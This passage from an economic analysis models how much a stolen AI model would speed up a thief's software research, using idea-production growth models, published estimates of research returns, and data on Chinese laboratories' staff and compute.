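| 2 years | 1.9-fold | 0.7 years | 9.8-fold | 2.5 years |
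| Final | 2.1-fold | 0.8 years | 12-fold | 2.7 years |

Two years after the theft, it would be hard to tell from the thief's rate of progress alone whether its research labor had doubled or increased tenfold. But its stock of ideas would be about five times as large after a tenfold increase as after a doubling.

The very high growth rates at the top of the first table occur only if the thief puts all the new labor to work on the first day. If the thief needs three months to get the copies running, the burst starts three months later. If it brings them into use gradually, the initial peak is lower and the gain takes longer to arrive. Neither delay changes the final gain, as long as labor eventually reaches k times its no-theft path. But when half of the log gain would otherwise arrive in under four months, a thief that starts slowly loses a good part of the early lead.

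Duplication also spreads the burst over a longer time. Suppose λ is 0.5 instead of 1, and β falls to 0.465 so that the return to research and trend growth stay the same. A tenfold step still produces a 12-fold gain and a 2.7-year advance. But growth now peaks at 3.2 times its trend instead of 10 times, and the half-time is just over a year.

### The economics of a rise in research intensity

This is the standard analysis of a rise in research intensity, the share of a country's people who work in research. If research intensity rises to k times its old level and stays there, research labor at every later date is k times what it would have been, as it is after the theft. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) solves the model for an economy whose research intensity has stopped changing, starting from any initial growth rate of A. Setting that initial rate to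 k^λ g* gives the formula for g(t) above.

Jones wanted to explain why the American economy grew at a steady 1.8% a year per person for over a century, with no burst that faded. Between 1950 and 1993, research intensity rose more than fourfold in the five large economies he studied (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom). Because the rise was continuous, new gains kept replacing those that were wearing off, and growth could stay constant at a rate well above its long-run value.

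Jones calculates that if research intensity had leveled off in 1950, productivity 50 years later would have been 32% lower if λ is 1 and 17% lower if λ is a quarter, assuming a return to research of 0.2. The comparison also suggests why a fast-growing thief might not show an obvious burst. If it was already adding chips and staff unusually fast, the theft could keep its growth fast for a while after those additions slowed.

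Atkeson, Burstein and Chatzikonstantinou (2018), in *Transitional Dynamics in Aggregate Models of Innovative Investment*, reduce the response to two statistics that apply across a wide class of growth models. The impact elasticity is the immediate rise in productivity growth for each percent of extra research labor. The persistence of the impulse is the share of a one-time gain in productivity that remains a year later. A lasting increase in research labor adds a new gain every year. Each gain gradually fades, and their total levels off when the new gains just replace what has faded.

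For a small step in the model used here, the impact elasticity is λg* a year and each impulse fades at the rate λn. Their ratio is g*/n, which equals the return to research, λ/β. The fade rate also equals βg*, so an impulse fades faster in a field where ideas accumulate quickly, because the field gets harder sooner.

That explains why economists usually expect these adjustments to take decades. Atkeson and colleagues consider a permanent 10% increase in research labor. In the version of their model closest to Jones's, American productivity is about 0.3% higher after one year, 2.9% higher after 20 years and 3.7% higher after a century. These figures assume that innovating firms do not take over products from their competitors. If they do, the gain is only 1.7% after 20 years but almost the same after a century. For the illustrative thief, a 10% step would deliver half of its log gain in about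 nine months.

*Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy* (Atkeson and Burstein, 2011) finds that even innovation subsidies costing about 1% of national output a year would have modest effects over 20 years, hard to distinguish from normal business cycle fluctuations, though the cumulative effects over much longer periods can be large. A theft could have a far more visible effect because it might increase research labor by 100% or 900% instead of 10%, in a field where the adjustment takes a few years. A country that moves people into research also loses the goods they used to produce, whereas the thief keeps its existing staff and has to find only the chips and electricity to run the copies.

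The two statistics are less reliable for steps of that size. Atkeson and colleagues derive them from a linear approximation, which works well for a 10% change. For a tenfold step, the approximation gives a 1.6-fold gain in A after three months, while the exact figure is 3.0-fold. Both eventually approach the same 12-fold gain.

Jones found the same problem when he calculated how slowly growth would decline if research intensity stopped rising. With λ at one half and population growth of 1% a year, the linear approximation implies that growth would take 139 years to fall halfway to its long-run rate. The exact solution, with a return to research of 0.2, gives 26 years. For the thief with a tenfold step, half of the extra growth is gone after about 40 days, compared with almost ten months under the approximation.

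## How the fishing-out parameter shapes the burst

For a given step factor k and duplication parameter λ, a higher fishing-out parameter β always reduces the thief's final gain. Whether it also shortens the burst depends on what else stays fixed.

The length of the burst depends on how fast research gets harder, which is β times the growth rate of A. A field with a high β and slow progress can get harder as fast as one with a low β and fast progress.

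### Thieves with the same workforce growth

If several thieves are on their balanced paths before the theft and their own research labor grows at the same rate, n, then β times trend growth equals λn for each of them. A thief with three times the β therefore has a third of the trend growth, and its research gets harder at the same pace. With λ = 1 and n = 0.86, the half-time after a tenfold step is 3.8 months and the final time advance is 2.7 years, whatever β is.

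But the amount of progress in those 2.7 years depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, A grows 5.6-fold a year on trend, and the final gain is 100-fold. At β = 1, A grows 2.4-fold a year and the gain is 10-fold. At β = 3, A grows 1.3-fold a year and the gain is about 2.2-fold.

In richer models, too, the timing depends mainly on workforce growth. In *Transitional Dynamics in R&D-based Models of Endogenous Growth*, Steger (2002) calibrated a model with physical capital, household saving and monopoly pricing, and varied its parameters one at a time. These changes had little effect on how fast the economy approached its balanced path, though population growth had the strongest effect. With the slow population growth of an ordinary economy, half of the gap took 137 years to close, or 102 years if a planner allocated resources optimally. These speeds apply close to the balanced path, so they are a poor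 guide to the first weeks after a large step.

### Thieves with the same rate of progress

Now suppose that an analyst knows how fast the thief's software was improving just before the theft, and that the thief's own workforce is constant. If A was growing at g0 = ln 3 a year, a tripling, then a higher β means that research was getting harder faster, and the burst is shorter as well as smaller. With k = 10 and λ = 1:

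| β | Time until growth is back at g0 | Gain after 1 week | Gain after 1 month | Gain after 1 year | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 months | 1.20-fold | 1.9-fold | 18-fold | 100-fold |
| 1 | 10 months | 1.19-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.7-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.15-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.2-fold |

After a week, β hardly matters. Growth has jumped to k^λ g0, but A has not yet risen enough to make research much harder. For a short time t, the log gain is therefore about

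(k^λ − 1) g0 t

which is 0.19 after a week in this example. The same formula holds for a thief on a balanced path, with g* in place of g0. β starts to matter as the thief uses up the easier problems, and after a year the three gains differ by a factor of nearly nine.

Atkeson and colleagues find the same pattern for the American economy, but over a much longer period. They compare versions of their model that differ in how much past discoveries help or hinder new research. If firms do not take over products from their competitors, a permanent 10% increase in research labor produces the same first-year gain in every version. With a β of 0.04, the gain reaches 5.6% after 20 years and 26% after a century. In the version closest to Jones's, which corresponds to a β of about 2.7, it reaches 2.9% after 20 years and 3.7% after a century. They conclude that uncertainty about this parameter matters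 little over 20 years but a great deal in the long run.

A period of 20 years is far too long for AI. Research labor that grows by 3.5% a year takes about 20 years to double, while the illustrative thief's own labor doubles in less than ten months. A tenfold step in labor shortens the period further, because the thief gets through the easy problems much faster than an economy that has added 10% to its research labor. An analyst can almost ignore β when forecasting the thief's progress over the next month, but needs a good estimate of it to forecast the next year.

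### Why the speed is harder to know than the gain

Trend growth and workforce growth together determine the return to research, λ/β, and therefore the final gain from a given step, but they don't determine λ or β separately. A field with little duplicated work where research gets harder quickly can have the same steady growth as one with heavy duplication where research gets harder slowly.

A theft would affect these two fields very differently at first. The table shows a tenfold step for the illustrative thief, with n = 0.86 and trend growth of 0.92. The return to research is about 1.07 in every row:

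| λ | β | Growth just after the theft, relative to trend | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years | Half-time | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 10 times | 7.1-fold | 9.8-fold | 3.8 months | 12-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.465 | 3.2 times | 3.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 12 months | 12-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.8 times | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.6 years | 12-fold |

If k measures research output rather than labor, λ can be set to 1, but n must then measure the growth of research output too. If half of the effect of extra staff is lost to duplication, a workforce that grows by 0.86 log points a year raises research output by only 0.43 log points a year. Combining a k measured in output with an n measured in headcount therefore makes the burst look faster than it is.

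Separating λ from β takes more data than estimating their ratio. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that the idea production function has three unknowns (λ, β and the constant δ), so even perfect data must include A at four or more dates, along with the research inputs in between. If progress varies randomly, more data is needed. The growth rate of the inputs must also change over time, because if labor and ideas have both grown steadily, each additional year of data only confirms the same ratio.

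A sudden change in research effort would make λ and β much easier to estimate. If labor rose tenfold overnight and growth immediately tripled, λ would be about 0.5, and β could be estimated from how quickly growth then slowed. The early months after a theft would provide this evidence to anyone who knew k and could observe the thief's progress. Before a theft, analysts have to rely on historical data in which research effort changed much more gradually.

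Older studies that estimated the two effects separately disagree widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates, many based on patents, from several countries. The exponent on research labor, λ, runs from 0.10 to 0.85, and a single study by Porter and Stern gives values from 0.20 to 0.85 in its different specifications. The exponent on the idea stock, 1 − β, runs from 0.02 to 1.44. At the top of that range β is negative, so past discoveries would make further percentage gains easier.

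Two meta-analyses that Erdil and colleagues cite are somewhat clearer. One finds only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which suggests a small positive β, and the other finds fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, which suggests a λ well below 1. If AI software were similar, the burst would look more like the lower rows of the table than the first row. But most of this evidence comes from whole economies, so it is a weak basis for choosing λ for a handful of AI companies.

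A λ estimated from gradual growth may also be wrong for a sudden step. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) notes that Jones's equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, the equation predicts almost unlimited software progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. The paper describes an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra research effort can achieve at once. Such a limit would slow growth at the start of the burst, when Jones's equation predicts the fastest growth.

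### The units of A

Comparing β across fields requires care because its value depends on how one measures A. Suppose one analyst defines A as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, and another uses the square root of that inverse. If training compute rises with the square of a model's size, the second measure shows how much larger a model the same compute can train. When the first measure rises 100-fold, the second rises 10-fold.

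More generally, let B = A^c. By the chain rule, dB/dt = c A^(c−1) × dA/dt, and substituting the idea production function gives

dB/dt = c δ S^λ B^(1−β/c)

The equation has the same form as before, but its fishing-out parameter is β/c. With c = 0.5, a β of 1 gives a parameter of 2, and the final gain from a tenfold step falls from 10-fold to 3.2-fold, even though the thief's software is equally good in both cases. The time advance and the half-time do not change, because neither formula contains A, so they are safer to compare across fields than the size of the gain.

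For some measures of efficiency, even the form of the equation changes. Erdil and colleagues observe that it may be unclear whether A should be a given measure, its logarithm or its exponential. They suggest choosing the version that eventually grows exponentially when research inputs do. If a benchmark score rises by a similar number of points each year, its exponential could meet this condition but the score itself would not.

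The choice of units matters when reading the 2020 study by Bloom, Jones and others on ordinary industries. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* reports that the study gives a β of 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, which makes the return to research about 0.3 if λ is 1. For computer chips, research effort grew by roughly 7% a year and chip density by 35%, so the return is about 5. A tenfold step up in research effort would eventually double the economy's productivity but multiply chip density by more than 100,000. Much of this gap may come from the units, because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double its economic value.

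### Estimates for software

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares the published estimates of the return to research for software. The last column of this table converts each into the eventual gain from a tenfold step:

| Field | Estimate by | λ/β | Range | Eventual gain for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 6.8-fold (3.4 to 13) |
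| AI models in general | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 12-fold (2.8 to 330) |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 16-fold (2.5 to 4,000) |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 18-fold (5.4 to 120) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 78-fold (12 to 1,600) |

The central estimates are all within a factor of about 2.3 of each other, which is closer than one might expect from such poor data. But the return to research is an exponent, so modest differences in it produce large differences in the gain when k is large. With k = 2 instead of 10, the central estimates imply gains of only 1.8-fold to 3.7-fold.

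The chess estimate has the narrowest range. It uses Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers have updated frequently, so there is a detailed record of how much less computation each version needs to play equally well. Progress jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks, so Erdil and colleagues use statistical models that allow for sudden jumps as well as small random changes. The range is narrow mostly because the data are good and the question is easier, since a chess program does far fewer things than a language model.

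Ho and Whitfill measure research effort in each field by counting published papers, then compare it with estimates of software progress. They acknowledge that this method has weaknesses. Language models use ideas from computer vision, such as residual connections (links that let information skip layers of a network), and a count of language papers leaves out the work behind those ideas. Ho and Whitfill also have only an average growth rate for software progress, so they have to assume that the rate was constant.

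A second method uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew by 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85. Compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and weighting it by that share gives growth in total research input of about 1.15 log points a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, so the return is about 0.96, roughly half the estimate for language models based on paper counts. This method leaves out research done elsewhere, including at universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including that research would lower input growth and raise the estimated return.

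The weight on compute strongly affects how much a thief gains. If the thief's labor rises tenfold and its experimental compute does not change, research output only about doubles with the two-thirds weight. The eventual gain in A is then about 2.1-fold, compared with 9-fold if both inputs had risen tenfold. With the lower weight of 0.45 from Greenblatt's formula, the gain would be about 3.8-fold. These corrections do not apply if k already accounts for scarce compute.

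Tadepalli's estimate divides 0.92, the growth rate of software efficiency, by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories. The 0.92 combines four sources whose estimates differ widely. Three put efficiency growth between 0.92 and 1.17 log points a year, based on the cost of running language models, the compute needed to train them, and progress in computer vision. The fourth counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, and puts growth at 0.09. According to that source, most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger.

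Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a similar point and adds that better training data may explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If so, the growth model does not describe a large part of A. A thief with few chips would also gain less from scale-dependent discoveries than the usual estimates suggest. Using 0.09 instead of 0.92 would lower the return to about 0.1, and a tenfold step would then raise A by less than 30%.

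Dividing growth rates is also less reliable with short data series, because the method works best when a field is close to its balanced path. Erdil and colleagues warn that the result can mislead when λ is small. A field with a small λ adjusts slowly, so it may still be responding to changes in research effort from years earlier. Staff growth at AI laboratories sped up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If software progress has not fully caught up, dividing its growth rate by recent staff growth understates the return to research. The size of any such error is hard to estimate from Tadepalli's data because the two growth rates cover different periods.

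Even the link between measured effort and progress can be hard to establish. Erdil and colleagues say that often no available measure of research inputs fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that extra research effort makes no difference. This probably reflects the limits of the data more than the nature of research, but it is still a good reason to treat the ranges in the table as minimum estimates of the uncertainty.

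### When β is close to zero

As β approaches zero, a level effect becomes hard to distinguish from a growth effect in practice. Suppose a thief has a constant workforce and software that improves threefold a year, and a theft doubles its labor, with λ = 1. If β is exactly zero, as in Romer's model, the growth rate doubles and stays there. If β is 0.04, the growth rate also doubles at first. Two years later it is still at 85% of that peak, and it takes more than 11 years to return to its old level.

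The American case shows the same thing on a longer timescale. With a β of 0.04, Atkeson and colleagues find that the gain after a century is almost five times the gain after 20 years. They note that for the first hundred years this version behaves much like a model with a permanent rise in the growth rate.

The estimates for software make a β this small unlikely unless λ is also very small. With λ = 1, a β of 0.04 would imply a return to research of 25, far above every range in the table. A β of 0.04 and a λ of about 0.04 would fit the observed growth rates, but ten times the labor would then raise growth by only about 10% at first, and half of the log gain would take almost 20 years to arrive. So the evidence allows a boost that lasts for decades, but it would be weak in any given year.

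### When β is very high

At the other extreme, very strong fishing-out can destabilize the return to trend. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, published in October 2026, extends the simple model by having progress happen in yearly steps and part of the existing stock of ideas become obsolete each year. When the stock is far above its balanced path, research becomes so hard that too few new ideas arrive to replace the obsolete ones. The stock falls below the path, research gets easier again, and the next year's discoveries can push it back above. The thief's progress would then alternate between fast and slow years instead of settling down.

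This requires rather extreme conditions. In the paper's main example, half of all ideas become obsolete every year and the population grows by 10% a year. Even then, the smooth return breaks down only when β exceeds about 4, and the paper's condition for cycles of every length is met only above about 7.6. If only 2% of ideas became obsolete each year, the smooth return would break down only above a β of about 100. The paper describes its cycle examples as a theoretical stress test, and the American economy's β of 3.1 is inside the stable region.

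AI software is probably further from the threshold. With a return to research near 1, β cannot be much above 1 unless λ is too, and a λ above 1 would mean that each researcher becomes more productive as their numbers grow. Some software becomes obsolete when hardware changes, but a thief that has learned how to train a model with half the compute normally still knows how a year later.

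## How the thief's existing research base shapes the burst

The step factor k depends on how much research labor the thief already has. If the stolen model supplies M researcher equivalents, and the thief's own labor just before the theft is S0, then

k = 1 + M/S0

The same number of copies can therefore transform a small laboratory's research effort and barely change a large one's.

### Three thieves with the same stolen labor

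The table compares three thieves whose own research labor starts at 50, 500 and 5,000 researchers. All three have the illustrative thief's parameters (λ = 1, β = 0.93 and n = 0.86) and start on their balanced paths. Each can run copies worth 1,000 researchers on the first day, then adds chips as fast as its own labor grows, which keeps k constant. The last two columns give long-run idea stocks as multiples of what the smallest thief would have had at the same date without a theft.

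| Own labor | k | Final gain in A | Final time advance | Half-time | Idea stock without the theft | Idea stock with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 26-fold | 3.5 years | 2.8 months | 1 | 26 |
| 500 | 3 | 3.3-fold | 1.3 years | 6.4 months | 12 | 39 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 1.2-fold | 2.5 months | 9 months | 141 | 172 |

The time advance is how long each thief would have needed to reach the same amount of labor on its own. If labor grows 2.4-fold a year, a thief starting at 50 needs three and a half years to reach 1,050, while the largest thief, starting at 5,000, needs only two and a half months to reach 6,000.

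The thief with the smallest research base multiplies its idea stock by 26 but still ends up with the smallest stock. The theft shrinks the largest thief's lead over it from 141-fold to 6.5-fold. It cannot reverse the order, because every thief adds the same 1,000 to its labor, and those that started with more still have more.

The theft adds similar absolute amounts to the three thieves' stocks: 25 units for the smallest, 27 for the middle one and 31 for the largest. With β close to 1, a thousand researchers add about the same amount to A each year regardless of how advanced the software already is. The smallest thief's gain is much larger relative to its own stock, which was very small before the theft.

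### Thieves that learn from others

That tiny stock is the least realistic part of the example, because a real group of 50 researchers can read published papers and download models whose developers have released the weights. The example assumes that the group works in isolation, with software 141 times less efficient than the largest thief's.

With λ = 1, the growth that the stolen labor adds just after the theft is

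δ M A^(−β)

The thief's own labor does not appear in this expression, so two thieves with equally advanced software get the same extra growth from the same M, whatever the size of their staff. For the largest thief in the table, the stolen labor adds about 0.18 log points a year to a trend of 0.92. If the 50-person thief had equally good software, it would also gain about 0.18, even though its k is 21. Its own staff had been contributing less than 0.01, and the rest of its progress came from other people's research.

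Chinese laboratories are closer to this second case. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counts 337 Chinese open models in 2025, up from 32 in 2022. Leading Chinese laboratories refine one another's models instead of each paying for its own pretraining (the first and usually most expensive stage of training). DeepSeek, for instance, built a small reasoning model on top of Alibaba's Qwen and reported that it outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. A small laboratory that can build on others' models has much better software than its headcount would suggest, so it has fewer easy problems left for a stolen model to solve.

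### Compute that rises with staff

The example also gives every thief the same M, but M depends on chips, and larger laboratories usually have more of them. If each thief can run two researcher equivalents for every one it already has, k is 3 for all of them. Each then gains 3.3-fold and 1.3 years, regardless of the size of its base.

Among Chinese startups, resources are only loosely tied to headcount. Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) put total staff in April at about 300 for Moonshot, over 400 for MiniMax and over 1,000 for Zhipu. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), Moonshot had raised about $7.5 billion that year by August. That is roughly $25 million per employee, though not all of the money will go on chips and the staff may have grown since April. Such a company could run far more copies of the model per employee than a fixed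 ratio of copies to staff implies.

The startups still have far less compute than the large platform companies. Huxiu reports that Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in a single quarter. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised about 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek and Zhipu are both building gigawatt-scale data centers, but they lack the platform companies' income from established businesses. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". Stealing a model would spare such a company the cost of the training run, but the company would still have to pay for the chips needed to use the model for research.

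National spending totals give only a rough idea of what a Chinese thief could run. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that China's AI build-out is 15% to 20% of the American level. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up 103% from the year before, which implies about $68 billion in 2025. Luong cites two other estimates for 2025, one of less than $40 billion and one of $98 billion. The estimates cover different companies, but anyone who infers M from national spending starts with an uncertainty of more than a factor of two.

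### Replacing the thief's own AI researchers

A laboratory that already uses its chips to run AI researchers has to shut down some of those researchers to make room for the better, stolen ones. The stolen copies then replace part of the thief's existing research labor, whereas so far we have assumed that they add to all of it.

Let s be the share of the thief's research labor that comes from its own AI models, and q the labor the stolen model supplies on the same chips, relative to the old one. If the thief replaces all of its old copies, then

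k = 1 + s(q − 1)

If the thief with a base of 500 gets half of that labor from people and half from AI, a stolen model that is five times as productive on the same chips turns the 250 from AI into 1,250. Total labor rises to 1,500, so k, the multiplier on the thief's research labor, is 3. If the stolen model is only 20% more productive, k is 1.1. If it is no better than the old model, the thief gains nothing, even if it is a fully automated researcher. Since s, the AI share of the base, cannot exceed 1, k can never exceed q, the stolen model's productivity relative to the old one.

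Even a thief that has never trained a model may already use an open-weight one, which the stolen model would replace. Suppose each of the three thieves has enough chips to run 1,000 researchers' worth of the stolen model, and already uses them to run an open-weight model that is a fifth as productive. The smallest thief's base is then equivalent to 250 researchers rather than 50. Its k falls from 21 to 4.2, its final gain from 26-fold to 4.7-fold, and its time advance from 3.5 years to 1.7. The largest thief's time advance falls only from 2.5 months to 2, because AI labor was a small part of its base.

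The size of q depends on how far the thief's best available model lags behind the stolen one. Luong notes that in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on an index of benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Going by that index alone, Moonshot would have gained almost nothing by replacing its own model with GPT-5.2. But later that year, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

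Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much research labor nine months of AI progress equals. They estimate that each log point of effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows at least fourfold, the leading models gain about 16 points a year, or 12 in nine months. In their formula for AI labor, N = K · C^γ, a 12-point gain lets the same chips supply 6 to 37 times as much labor.

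This range probably overstates q. It has the weakness of every calculation that converts quality into numbers of weaker researchers, and it doesn't separately account for the extra chips that each copy of a stolen model might need. But a thief might steal an unreleased model, which would make the lag longer than public comparisons suggest. The thief could also move chips from serving customers to research, since each chip would now do more there. The theft would then replace some AI labor as well as adding more.

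### What the base has to supply

Even with enough chips, a thief needs people who can choose problems for the copies and judge their results. In the developers' reports that Cunningham and colleagues review, recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but they often fail at complex debugging. A thief's staff would therefore more often have to work out why an experiment went wrong than make it run faster.

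With 1,000 researcher equivalents, each person would have to supervise 20 at the smallest thief and two at the middle one, while the largest thief would have five people for each equivalent. The smallest thief's ratio is far above OpenAI's three agent-workdays per human workday. If the stolen model can do only half of all research tasks, the smallest thief's k falls from 21 to 4.8 under the task model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, while the largest thief's stays at 1.2.

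Experiments need compute too. According to work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they already take up most of the research compute at Chinese companies, as they do at OpenAI. A thief using the stolen model for research would want to run more of them.

Copies of the stolen model may compete less with experiments for chips in China than elsewhere. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) studied recruitment at six Chinese companies in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. Their best guess is that these companies often run models on Chinese chips but rarely pretrain large ones on them, and still depend on Nvidia chips for that. A stolen model that ran well on Chinese chips would leave more of the Nvidia chips free for experiments. The evidence is indirect, because job advertisements do not show how many chips of each kind a company has.

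### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define a company's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows. Research and development therefore produces both new knowledge and the ability to use knowledge from outside the company.

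On this account, a company can't easily make up for missing expertise by buying it. A research team's effectiveness depends in large part on knowing its own company's routines and needs, which newcomers learn only through experience. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study that found considerable delays before new technical staff became fully integrated. They also doubt that a few well-informed people can make up for colleagues who lack the background to understand what they pass on. A 50-person laboratory that suddenly gained a thousand researchers' worth of AI labor would face both difficulties.

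Their statistical evidence covers 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the 1970s. They reasoned that if research builds absorptive capacity, companies should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to learn. Companies did tend to spend more in industries where basic science mattered more, but not in those where applied science mattered more. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, perhaps because it was moving so fast that companies needed more research just to keep up. These results support the theory only indirectly, because the data measure how much companies spent on research and not how well they used outside knowledge.

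It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to a stolen AI model. Cohen and Levinthal allow for an extreme case in which a company needs no special expertise to use outside knowledge, so its own research doesn't affect how much it can use. A model that takes instructions in plain language is closer to this extreme than a chemical process or a chip design, and it could also help the thief's staff understand its results. But the staff still have to decide which results to build on, and they will choose badly more often if they have little experience of training models.

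If the thief converts only a share a of the stolen labor M into useful research, its absorptive capacity enters the growth model as k = 1 + aM/S0. A lower a does not by itself remove a small thief's advantage. If M is 1,000 and a 50-person thief converts 10% of it while a 500-person thief converts 70%, k is 3 for the first and 2.4 for the second. Because the 500-person thief's base is ten times as large, it has the larger k only if it converts more than ten times as large a share. That could happen if laboratories below some minimum size can hardly use the copies at all.

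Chinese laboratories are probably above any such minimum. Brookings points to innovations in their published work and to the large share of Chinese researchers at leading conferences, as much as half at NeurIPS in 2022. Chinese laboratories do ask for less experience in their job advertisements than American ones, an average of 1.6 years against 5.5, according to Wu and colleagues. But part of this gap comes from counting campus recruitment as zero years, and the Chinese average is 3.4 among advertisements that state a figure. Experience is also only a rough guide to what people know.

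Cohen and Levinthal's concept of lockout applies better to other thieves, such as a government agency or industrial company with many chips and no history of AI research. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to catch up, because it no longer recognizes which developments matter and has to pay more to rebuild its expertise. These thieves would start with a similar disadvantage.

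### Which thief gains most

The step factors for the three thieves under each assumption, taken separately, are:

| Assumption | k, base of 50 | k, base of 500 | k, base of 5,000 | Largest proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every thief adds 1,000 researcher equivalents | 21 | 3 | 1.2 | Smallest |
| Chips are proportional to the base | 3 | 3 | 3 | All equal |
| Copies replace an open-weight model a fifth as productive | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.15 | Smallest |
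| The stolen model can do half of all research tasks | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 | Smallest |
| Experimental compute does not increase | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | Smallest |
| The thieves convert 1%, 50% and 99% of the 1,000 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 | Middle |

The fifth row uses Greenblatt's formula with compute held fixed. The largest thief gets the largest proportional gain only if it has more chips per researcher than the smaller thieves, or if they can barely use their chips. It still has the largest stock of ideas in every row.

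Replacement is the most realistic starting point for a Chinese laboratory at the end of 2026, because such a laboratory already has its own capable models and access to everyone else's open ones. Its k then depends more on how far those models lag behind the stolen one than on how many people it employs. A k of 21 would require a thief with plenty of chips but hardly any AI labor, and such a thief is also the most likely to lack the people who could put a thousand new researchers to work.

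## Whether the boost lasts

A "one-time boost" could either multiply the thief's labor by a lasting factor or add a fixed number of AI researchers. So far k has been a lasting multiple, which leaves a lasting gain in A. If the theft adds a fixed number of AI researchers to a base that keeps growing, they make up an ever smaller share of the thief's labor, and even the level effect disappears.

### A fixed number of extra researchers

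Suppose the theft adds (k − 1)S0 researcher equivalents on the first day and no more after that, where S0 is the thief's labor just before the theft. With λ = 1, A^β rises by βδS a year. On the balanced path βδS0 equals n A0^β, so the stolen researchers add (k − 1)n A0^β to A^β every year. After t years they have added (k − 1)nt A0^β. The thief's own labor would by then have raised A^β to A0^β e^(nt) without any theft. Dividing the total by this amount gives the gain over the no-theft path Ā:

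(A/Ā)^β = 1 + (k − 1) nt e^(−nt)

The stolen researchers' contribution grows linearly, while the no-theft path grows exponentially and eventually becomes much larger. The ratio (A/Ā)^β peaks at 1 + (k − 1)/e when t = 1/n, then falls back toward 1. When λ is below 1, there is no equally simple formula, but the gain still shrinks toward zero.

For the illustrative thief, whose own labor grows at n = 0.86, the peak comes after 14 months. If k was 3 on the first day, A^β is then about 1.74 times its no-theft value. With β = 0.93, that makes A itself 1.8 times as high, and the time advance is about eight months. If k was 10, A^β is about 4.3 times its no-theft value, A is 4.8 times as high, and the time advance is about 1.7 years.

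Unlike with a lasting multiple, growth also drops below trend as soon as the gain has peaked, because the thief has already solved many of the easier problems and its labor is no longer unusually large for its stage. If k was 10, growth is about 39% below trend three years after the theft. The thief's idea stock would still be three times what it would have been without the theft, but an observer who saw only those years of slow growth might conclude that the theft had harmed the thief.

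*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* shows the same pattern in a model of a whole economy. In one simulation, the share of savings that goes into research rises for ten periods and then returns to its old value. Technology grows faster than usual during those ten periods and slower than usual afterward, so the temporary increase has no lasting effect on the level of technology.

A boost with no lasting effect can still give the thief a long advantage. With k = 10, the thief keeps more than half of its peak log gain until almost four years after the theft. AI changes so fast that what happens after that may not matter.

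### Whether the copies multiply

Whoever steals the model can run as many copies as their chips allow, so the added labor stays fixed only if the number of chips does. A government agency with a single computing cluster and no budget for another would be close to this case. A company that buys more chips every year can run more copies every year, which brings it closer to the lasting multiple.

Cases in between are easy to calculate. If the stolen labor grows at a rate m, which may differ from the growth of the thief's own labor, then with λ = 1

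(A/Ā)^β = 1 + (k − 1)(n/m)(e^(mt) − 1)e^(−nt)

When m equals n, this is the formula for a lasting multiple. When m is smaller than n, the gain eventually fades at the rate n − m. The table shows the gain in A for the illustrative thief with k = 10. The middle column assumes that the number of copies doubles every year, about as fast as Rhodium expects AI spending by large Chinese companies to grow in 2026.

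| Time since the theft | Fixed number of copies | Copies double each year | Copies keep pace with the thief's own labor |
|---|---|---|---|
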